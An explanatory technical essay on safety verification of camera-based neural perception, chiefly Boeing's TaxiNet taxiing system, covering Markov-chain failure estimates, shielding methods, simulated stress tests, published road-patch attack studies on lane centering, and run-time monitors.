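The model divides positions within 8 m of the centerline into five bands, each 3.2 m wide, and headings within 35° into three bands: left, straight and right. "Straight" covers everything within about 11.7° of the runway's direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing with known positions and headings, and counted how often each true band led to each estimated one. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

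| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The controller can steer left, right or straight ahead. If the estimated position is central, the controller steers to correct any estimated heading error. If the aircraft seems to be off to one side, the controller steers towards the line, or straight ahead if the aircraft already seems to be pointing towards it.

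In the motion model, an aircraft that points straight ahead and turns right ends up one band further right and pointing right. If it then keeps that heading, it moves another band to the right. If it turns left instead, it points straight ahead again without moving sideways, and if it turns right again, it exceeds the 35° limit.

Together, these rules give a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The program PRISM computes the probability that the chain reaches a forbidden state within a given number of steps.

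### The first steps by hand

The aircraft starts in the central band, pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet estimates this position correctly in 84.2 percent of images, and places the aircraft too far right in 14.8 percent and too far left in 1.0 percent. The controller turns right if TaxiNet estimates a central position and a left heading, which has a probability of 0.842 × 0.304, or 25.6 percent. It also turns right if the estimated position is left and the estimated heading is not right, which adds 1.0 percent. So after one step, the aircraft has a 26.6 percent probability of being one band to the right and a 12.1 percent probability of being one band to the left. Otherwise, it is still in the central band.

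An aircraft that has moved to the right needs to turn left. With the error rates for that position and heading, it does so 76.4 percent of the time. It goes straight 19.9 percent of the time, which takes it into the outermost band, and turns further right 3.7 percent of the time, which exceeds the heading limit. After two steps, the probability is 5.3 percent that the aircraft is in the outer right band and still pointing outward, and 1.0 percent that it has exceeded the heading limit.

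From the outer band, the aircraft has a 17.2 percent chance of going straight and leaving the taxiway. The probability of leaving within three steps is 5.3 percent times 17.2 percent, or 0.91 percent. The left side adds less than 0.01 percentage points. Nearly all the risk is on the right because TaxiNet misclassifies a straight heading as left much more often than as right, and the controller corrects by steering right.

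### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time check that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of neuron values that occurred only when the estimate was off by more than 1 m or 5°. When an image produces one of these patterns, the system takes another picture. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts.

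Of the 11,108 images, 82.1 percent pass. On those, TaxiNet picks the correct heading band 76 percent of the time, up from 70, and the correct position band 66 percent of the time, up from 62. But when the aircraft is one band to the right, the share of correct position estimates falls from 65.8 to 62.8 percent.

The published transition probabilities lead to these results:

| Limit broken | Steps | Without the check | With the check |
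|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m off centre | 3 | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| 35° off heading | 3 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 8 m off centre | 29 | about 21% | about 14% |
| 35° off heading | 29 | about 25% | about 13% |

A run ends as soon as it breaks either limit, so the two probabilities can be added. Without the check, nearly half of all runs fail within 29 steps.

The entries in the tables are estimates from a finite number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to turn the counts into confidence intervals for the final probabilities, at confidence levels from 95 to 99 percent. The intervals were narrower with the check than without it. The calculation could cover at most three steps within two hours. They also had to leave out mistakes that never occurred in the data, although a shorter test suggested that this made little difference.

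A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.0 percent for the 0.91 percent estimate. FACT's intervals are probably wider because they are designed to be conservative. Either way, the number of images is not the main source of uncertainty.

The motion model is coarse. An aircraft moving at 5 m/s would have to point about 40° outward to move 3.2 m sideways in one second, so each step must either represent several seconds or exaggerate the movement. The central band also extends to 1.6 m, which is too wide for checking Boeing's 1.5 m requirement. The failure rates are therefore more useful for comparing versions of the system than as predictions.

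### When the same mistake repeats

The larger problem is that the chain draws a new error for each frame, regardless of earlier errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that images are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. But the same shadow, worn line or marking can affect many frames in a row.

Suppose the taxiway's edge is 8 m to the right of the line. Each wrong estimate moves the aircraft 2 m to the right, and each correct one brings it 2 m back unless it is already on the line. One estimate in ten is wrong.

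If each frame independently has a 10 percent chance of error, the aircraft reaches the edge within 16 frames in about 0.14 percent of runs. Suppose instead that one run in ten has a shadow along the taxiway, and that every estimate is wrong in those runs and correct in the rest. The error rate per frame is still 10 percent, so the confusion matrix is the same, but the aircraft reaches the edge in 10 percent of runs, about 70 times as often.

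A longer run doesn't always increase the risk. With fresh draws, the aircraft takes 9,220 frames on average to reach the edge, so at one frame a second it would almost certainly reach it within a full day. In the other case, 90 percent of runs never reach the edge, however long they last.

TaxiNet's heading table is consistent with the same effect. It gives a 10.7 percent chance of mistaking a right heading for a left one, and a 30.4 percent chance of mistaking a straight heading for a left one. Suppose that in 10.7 percent of runs, something on the ground makes every heading look like a left one, and that the remaining mistakes are spread over the other runs so that the overall error rates still match the table. In an affected run, the controller steers the aircraft right from the centre. It then tends to steer straight, because the aircraft is right of the line and seems to be heading left,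 back towards it.

If the position errors are still drawn again each time, the aircraft leaves the taxiway within three steps in 43 percent of the affected runs. That is 4.6 percent of all runs, about five times the 0.91 percent that the chain gives for the same table.

The run-time check also relies on each picture being an independent draw. If each new picture has a separate 17.9 percent chance of rejection, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But ten pictures of the same shadow would probably all be rejected or all pass. Rejecting them all stops the aircraft, which is inconvenient but safe, whereas if they all pass, the check does nothing about the repeated error.

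### Separate tables for bright and dark

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) removed part of this problem by splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark sets. TaxiNet picked the correct heading band in 91.25 percent of the bright images but only 53.87 percent of the dark ones. The errors in the dark images were also heavily skewed to one side. When the aircraft was in the central band and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet estimated the correct state 499 times in the dark and a left heading 621 times.

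They built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and ran each for 20 steps at a time. For every starting state, a summary of those 20 steps gives the probability of failure, b, and the probabilities of ending in each of the other states, A. Two periods in a row then have a combined failure probability of

b(first) + A(first) × b(second)

so any sequence of bright and dark periods takes little extra computing. The table below shows the highest failure probability over 40 steps for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90 percent. Failure means breaking either limit.

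| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed at random each step | Mixed at random each step | 30.7% |

The mixed figure is roughly right as an average. TaxiNet's accuracy on the two sets implies that about 43 percent of the images are bright. If that share of runs were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, about 33 percent would fail. But if an airport allowed taxiing only in bright light, its failure rate would be about a tenth of the mixed figure, which a single table can't show.

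Watson and colleagues also counted position and heading errors together, whereas Păsăreanu and colleagues treated them as independent. This choice seems to matter a great deal, since with the same motion rules, the separate tables give a failure probability of about 58 percent over 40 steps, almost twice the mixed figure. This is probably because the position and heading errors in one image often partly cancel in the steering.

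Watson and colleagues also give a bound that holds for any order of bright and dark periods. It requires a condition on the aircraft's likely states at the start of a period. From any start that meets the condition, the chance of failure during the period must be at most ε, and the aircraft must meet the condition again at the end if it hasn't failed. The chance of failure over k periods is then at most

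1 − (1 − ε)^k

If all periods are bright, ε can be 1 percent, which bounds the probability of leaving the taxiway at 9.6 percent over ten periods. If dark periods may occur at any time, ε is 30.6 percent and the bound reaches 84 percent after five periods. The method doesn't require a forecast of the lighting, but the bound is loose.

Errors within each period are still drawn independently. Watson and colleagues assume that the light and the aircraft's state fully determine the probabilities, so a shadow that falls across the line in bright sun needs its own table. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 analysis of the same taxiing system, allows arbitrarily wrong estimates, including errors that repeat in any pattern. But as Watson and colleagues point out, methods that set conditions for perception can't quantify safety when perception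 fails to meet them.

### Blocking actions that may be unsafe

A shield can also use the same models while the aircraft is moving. A shield is a filter between the controller and the vehicle that blocks actions that are too risky. If the true state were known, the shield could compute each action's probability of leading to failure within the next few steps and block the action if that probability exceeds a limit λ.

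Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) adapted this to uncertain estimates in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Conformal prediction turns each image into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If the set includes one state where the aircraft is far to the left and pointing left, and another where it is far to the right and pointing right, there may be no action that is acceptable in both. The aircraft then has to stop or call for help.

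The proved guarantee applies only to perfect perception. In that case, the chance of failure over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n, provided the aircraft never gets stuck. With λ at 10 percent, this bound is already 96 percent after 30 steps. With real perception, the chosen probability may no longer hold, because Scarbro and colleagues collected the calibration data while the vehicle took random actions, and the shield changes which states the vehicle visits. They note this gap and leave it for future work.

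They tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot that follows a taxiway line, using 5,500 camera images. Requiring higher confidence enlarged the predicted sets, which reduced failures but left the robot stuck more often. At 95 percent confidence, the robot completed more runs than with a shield that used only the single best estimate. At higher confidence levels, it completed fewer runs than with that shield because it usually got stuck. PRISM computed these results from a table of predicted sets, so here too a set was drawn anew for every frame.

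### Keeping track of what is likely

A conformal set treats a likely state and an unlikely one alike, and ignores earlier images. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, used both kinds of information. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which the controller never sees the true state and instead keeps a belief, meaning a probability for every state. After each action and new estimate, the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

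new belief in s ∝ (chance of this estimate in s) × (chance of having moved to s)

The probabilities of each estimate come from a confusion matrix, so Scarbro and Mangal replaced each probability with a confidence interval. The shield then has to consider a range of beliefs. In an example like theirs, the aircraft has a 40 to 60 percent chance of being left of the line, and is otherwise right of it. The next estimate is "left", which has a 70 to 90 percent chance of occurring if the aircraft is on the left and a 20 to 40 percent chance if it is on the right. The probability that the aircraft is on the left is now between 54 and 87 percent. If an action is safe only on the left and the shield requires 60 percent certainty, the shield blocks the action because the probability could be as low as 54 percent.

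The theorem guarantees that the aircraft stays safe over H steps with a probability of at least β^H, where β is the required certainty. This holds if the true error rates lie within their intervals and each permitted action is sure to keep the aircraft in a safe state when the action suits the aircraft's true state. For taxiing with β at 95 percent and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 36 percent.

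Scarbro and Mangal ran 200 simulated 20-step runs with the TaxiNet error rates for each setting. The table compares their shield with two simpler ones, each at the setting with the fewest failures:

| Shield | Test | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of beliefs | Ordinary | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Range of beliefs | Adversarial | 27% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| Single belief | Ordinary | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
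| Single belief | Adversarial | 37.5% | 14% | 48.5% |
| Latest estimate only | Ordinary | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Latest estimate only | Adversarial | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |

Using past estimates clearly helps, since the shield without them avoids failure only by stopping nearly every run. The benefit of using a range of beliefs instead of a single one is less certain. At a slightly lower β, the single-belief shield completed 63 percent of ordinary runs safely, with about the same failure rate as in the table. The 25.5 percent is also the best result from nine settings, and a stricter setting of the same shield failed in 34 percent of runs.

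They also compared these shields with the conformal one, using error rates from the simulated robot. The conformal shield failed least, in 12.5 percent of ordinary runs, but got stuck in 85.5 percent. The range-of-beliefs shield failed in 32 percent and got stuck in 46 percent. At the settings with the most safe runs, the conformal shield completed 25 percent and the single-belief shield 38 percent. (The caption gives 200 runs for every entry, but the confidence intervals for the belief-based shields match 100.)

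### What "adversarial" means in this test

In the adversarial test, a search program looks for the error table within the confidence intervals that causes the most failures, and that table stays fixed for the whole run. This accounts for chance error in the measured error rates, but each frame's error is still drawn anew at random from the table. The test doesn't alter any images, and a sticker on the taxiway could cause error rates far outside the intervals.

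The search was also weak. It tested each candidate table with only five runs, and at one setting the range-of-beliefs shield failed less often in the adversarial test (35 percent) than in the ordinary one (43.5 percent). The shield could not fail less often in a true worst case within the intervals than in an ordinary case, except by chance.

Repeated errors could do more harm to a shield that keeps a belief than to one that doesn't, because a shield with a belief treats every estimate as new evidence. With TaxiNet's heading table, an estimate of "left" is 3.1 times as likely when the aircraft points left as when it points straight ahead. If the two headings are equally likely at first and the aircraft's heading doesn't change, one such estimate raises the belief in "left" to 76 percent, three raise it to 97 percent and five to 99.7 percent. If the same shadow causes all five, they provide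 little more evidence than one, but the shield still assigns a probability of 99.7 percent to a heading that may be wrong.

One remedy would be to add the shadow to the hidden state and give it its own error table, much as Watson and colleagues did for light and dark. The belief would then include the possibility that several estimates share one cause. But engineers would need images of each such condition to measure its error rates.

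## Failures found in simulation, attacks and physical trials

A simulated run that stays on the runway doesn't prove that the next one will. Failed runs are more informative because we can check whether they violate an assumption behind the proofs. Most published searches for such failures in the taxiing aircraft date from 2020 to 2024.

### Noise that steers the aircraft off the runway

Julian and colleagues looked for the most likely image noise that would take the aircraft more than 10 m off the line. Their method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to control the environment instead of the vehicle. For each image, the search program chooses a limit δ on how much any pixel may change, and whether to push the steering left or right. The verification tool Marabou then finds the noise within that limit that shifts the steering furthest in that direction. The program therefore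 chooses one number per image instead of 128.

The program gets a higher score for more likely noise and receives a large penalty if the aircraft stays on the runway. The likelihood of the noise follows a bell curve centered on zero, and the published scores match a standard deviation of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Largest change per pixel | Images needed to leave the runway |
|---|---|
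| 0.020 | No failure found, never more than 5 m off the line |
| 0.027 | No failure found |
| 0.028 | 26 |
| 0.035 | 21 |
| 0.040 | 11 |

At a noise level of 0.040, noise that always pushes left is enough to steer the aircraft off the runway. At 0.035 it isn't, so the program first turns the aircraft right and then sharply left, across the centerline and off the runway. It is surprising that timing matters this much, because in the linearised loop, well-timed errors push the aircraft only 0.3 percent further than constant ones. But Julian and colleagues used different steering gains, and their noise had more effect in some places than in others. The network was easiest to mislead as the aircraft crossed the centerline in a gap between two dashes. When they replayed the noise policy from other points along the runway, only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge.

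The noise also darkened the lines at the sides of the runway until they were hard to see, which suggests that the network relies on them. Julian and colleagues didn't retrain the network.

Ordinary camera noise is very unlikely to have this effect. When the program used the worst of 5,000 random patterns for each image instead of Marabou's, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m, even at 0.035.

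### Shadows, dim mornings and a runway intersection

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* tested Boeing's full-size TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches simulated conditions for failures. The search varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and heading, but not individual pixels. In each 30-second run, the aircraft had to meet the weaker version of Boeing's requirement, which gives it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of the line.

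In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement 55.2 percent of the time and left the runway 9.1 percent of the time. It did badly in dim early-morning light. It also veered off about 1,450 m down the runway, where another runway crosses and the centerline and edge markings disappear.

Performance also fluctuated on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. A tyre mark drawn on the runway had a negligible effect.

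Every run that had failed met the requirement when the controller received the true position and heading, so the network's estimates caused the failures, not the steering law. This supports the part of the closed-loop argument that links small estimation errors to small deviations, and it does so in X-Plane, whose aircraft model is more detailed than the two equations used in the proofs.

The researchers then trained new networks on the same number of images as the original:

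| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images near the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining cut runway departures by a factor of 18, but one run in seven still exceeded Boeing's 1.5 m limit. Large errors were apparently easier to remove than errors of a metre or two, which matter most for meeting that limit.

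Fixing one weakness could also create others. The network trained with more intersection images rarely left the runway there, though it still typically strayed several metres. It did worse than the other new networks on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, further training on extra intersection images reduced the 82 percent network's success rate to 73 percent. Engineers therefore have to repeat the whole test after retraining, not just the cases that failed before.

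### Working backward from the runway edge

Chakraborty and Bansal used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to find the starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway. They took an X-Plane image at every point of a grid with 101 sideways positions, 101 distances along the runway and 101 headings, recorded how the controller steered, and calculated backward from the 10 m edge. The analysis took about 6.5 hours because it needs only one image per grid point, however many runs pass through that point. They estimated that simulating a run from every point would take 67.5 days. The result is approximate because the network could behave differently between grid points.

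In the morning, 110 m along the runway, the network misidentified a painted strip at the side as the centerline, and the controller steered the aircraft off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the strip in the images, the aircraft taxied successfully from the same start. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find this failure once.

At night the strip was too dim to mislead the network, and the aircraft stayed on the runway. But at 190 m the centerline was also too dim, and the aircraft left the runway from a start that was safe in the morning. Failures were more common to the right of the centerline, because the camera is on the right wing and captures less of the runway from there.

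The failure caused by the strip fits the earlier formula for a steady position error. If the network mistakes a strip 9 m away for the centerline, the controller steers the aircraft onto the strip.

### A detector that slows the aircraft

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, extended the search to five runways, three times of day, and clear or overcast skies. Clouds and the aircraft's evening shadow made little difference. That differs from the VerifAI result, perhaps because this system shrinks and averages the image first, which can hide dark marks.

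They also trained a second network to detect images from unsafe states. The training images came from three runways in the morning and at night, and the tests used evening images from those runways and two others. They set the detector to catch 99.5 percent of unsafe images, and it caught 99.2 percent on average. On the San Francisco runway, which was not in the training data, it caught nearly all the unsafe images but misclassified almost 30 percent of all images, mostly by flagging safe ones as unsafe.

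Slowing the aircraft by 0.01 m/s each time the detector flags an image reduced the unsafe share of the analysed states from 25.75 to 14.83 percent.

The improvement could be smaller on a real aircraft. The system can process 25 images a second, so if it flags every image, the aircraft needs 20 seconds and 50 m to stop from 5 m/s. An aircraft pointing steadily 10° outward moves 8.7 m sideways in that distance. The motion model also keeps the aircraft's turn rate the same as it slows down, which tightens its turn. In the dynamics model used for the taxiing proofs, the turn rate falls with speed, so slowing down barely changes the path unless the aircraft stops.

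### Whether these failures contradict the proofs

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* reused the network from the stress-testing study with new steering gains. Image noise had caused that network to steer the aircraft off the runway in 2020, and the 2021 paper proved it safe with the new gains. The two results are compatible because the proof covers only images from the generator, and Katz and colleagues left added pixel noise to future work. The generator's latents are meant to represent the gaps between centerline dashes, but the proof does not cover a gap combined with noise.

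The training image that the generator reproduced worst differed from the closest generated image by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. Even an error this small could affect steering, because the stress tests suggest that the network relies on those lines.

The painted strip is probably also outside the set of images the proof covers. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on a 200 m stretch that starts about 300 m down the runway, while Chakraborty and Bansal searched from 100 to 250 m. If both measured from the same point, the two stretches don't overlap. The proof doesn't cover night either, because other times of day were left to future work.

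Even so, the strip is a more serious problem for the proof's practical value than the noise, because nobody tampered with the images. Chakraborty and Bansal cite the 2021 paper for their network's design, so they appear to have tested the same network. It failed on the same runway, in ordinary morning light, perhaps only 200 m from the stretch the proof covers.

VerifAI found these failures in Boeing's larger network, which the exhaustive proofs don't cover. But they conflict with the assumption of independent errors used to compute the probabilities of leaving the taxiway, because the aircraft's shadow stays in view much longer than a 30-second run. A measured error bound based on images from the rest of the runway would also probably not hold at the intersection.

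To contradict the generator proof itself, a search would have to find an image within the proof's set that makes the network steer outside the calculated range, and these searches weren't designed to do that.

### Why the error on one image predicts little

Researchers often score an attack or a network by its error on individual images. In a car, one bad image has almost no effect, because steering speed is limited. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives the limit for OpenPilot, a production lane-centering system, as 0.25° every hundredth of a second. Even if one image results in a steering command of 90°, the steering turns by at most 1.25° before the next image. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 mm.

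Errors in the same direction add up quickly, though. While the steering keeps turning at its maximum rate, the car's sideways movement grows with the cube of time, so 20 consecutive images move it about 8,000 times as far as one. A car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m, whose steering wheel turns 15 times as far as its front wheels, would move sideways about 0.1 mm after one image and 0.7 m after 20 images, or one second. If the 20 bad images were scattered through a long drive instead, the controller could correct each small error before the next.

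The vehicle's position and heading matter as well. Chakraborty and colleagues marked every state where the taxiing network's error exceeded a threshold and compared these with the states from which the aircraft left the runway. The aircraft recovered and taxied normally from some states with large errors, but left the runway from some states with small ones. Changing the threshold didn't remove this mismatch.

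They also trained five versions of the network and treated disagreement between them as a warning. In some dangerous states all five agreed on a wrong estimate, and in some harmless ones they disagreed.

### Road patches and production lane centering

Tests of road patches measure the effect on the vehicle over many images. In a preliminary study, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), Sato, Shen and colleagues used such patches to make a lane-keeping system leave its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds.

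The larger study tested OpenPilot in 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives. An attack counted as successful if it moved the car 0.735 m sideways on a highway, or 0.285 m on a local road, within 2.5 seconds. Those distances take a typical car over the lane line, and 2.5 seconds is an average driver's reaction time. At least 97.5 percent of the attacks succeeded, in 0.903 seconds or less on average, so a driver who started to react when the patch first took effect would usually be too late.

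In a driving simulator, the attacked car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. Sato and colleagues also ran ten trials with a real car, which hit a dummy obstacle each time, even with automatic emergency braking on. They injected a recorded attack into the car's system instead of putting a patch in front of its camera, so the trials show how a real car responds to the wrong steering, but not whether a patch would fool its camera on a real road.

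These attacks don't contradict the lane-keeping proof based on LaneNet, because its error measurements came from untampered images. The proof also covers a vehicle moving at 2.8 m/s, which travels only about 2.5 m in 0.9 seconds. A car at 45 mph travels 18 m in that time, so a wrong heading takes it much further sideways before the controller can correct it.

### Monitors and trials with an aircraft

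Another way to deal with these failures is to assume that the network will sometimes be wrong and add a simpler system that can take over. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) argues for this approach because current methods can't verify and certify aircraft systems with learned components. The taxiing version in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) aims to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and avoid unnecessary stops. It uses several monitors based on conventional algorithms. Some check whether the network's outputs are inconsistent or out of range, and others check the aircraft's position directly.

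With a reliable position monitor, safety no longer depends on the network's accuracy, but the monitor has to act early enough. Suppose the aircraft points 10° outward at 5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² after a one-second delay. It travels 17.5 m before stopping, which takes it 3 m closer to the edge. If the monitor's position estimate can be off by 1 m, the monitor has to act when the aircraft appears to be 4 m from the edge. A larger margin would be safer but cause more unnecessary stops. Another question in the Collins slides is whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. If they can't, the architecture only moves the verification problem from the network to the monitors and backup.

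Collins Aerospace demonstrated the run-time assurance architecture on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform with a simulated defect in the network, and the monitors intervened to keep the system safe. According to Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, the demonstration also included formal analysis of the architecture and formal synthesis of its most critical components. The demonstration is some evidence that monitors can contain a faulty network, but a single simulated defect is little evidence of how they would handle a shadow or a misleading strip.

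Boeing (2025) describes a later trial of new taxiing features on a Cessna Caravan, with pilots on board, at NASA's Ames Research Center. Engineers in a trailer transcribed air traffic control instructions and sent them to the aircraft, where the crew confirmed them and then either taxied manually or switched on automatic taxiing. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that the experimental system was based on machine learning. The demonstrations were part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to work out what regulators should require of such systems.

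The NASA site was pristine, so Boeing recreated normal airport activity digitally. That is a reasonable way to test how a crew handles taxi instructions, but it doesn't expose the camera to a busy airport. To test a bound on lateral deviation, engineers would have to record the aircraft's true position alongside each estimate, including at intersections, near side markings and in low light.
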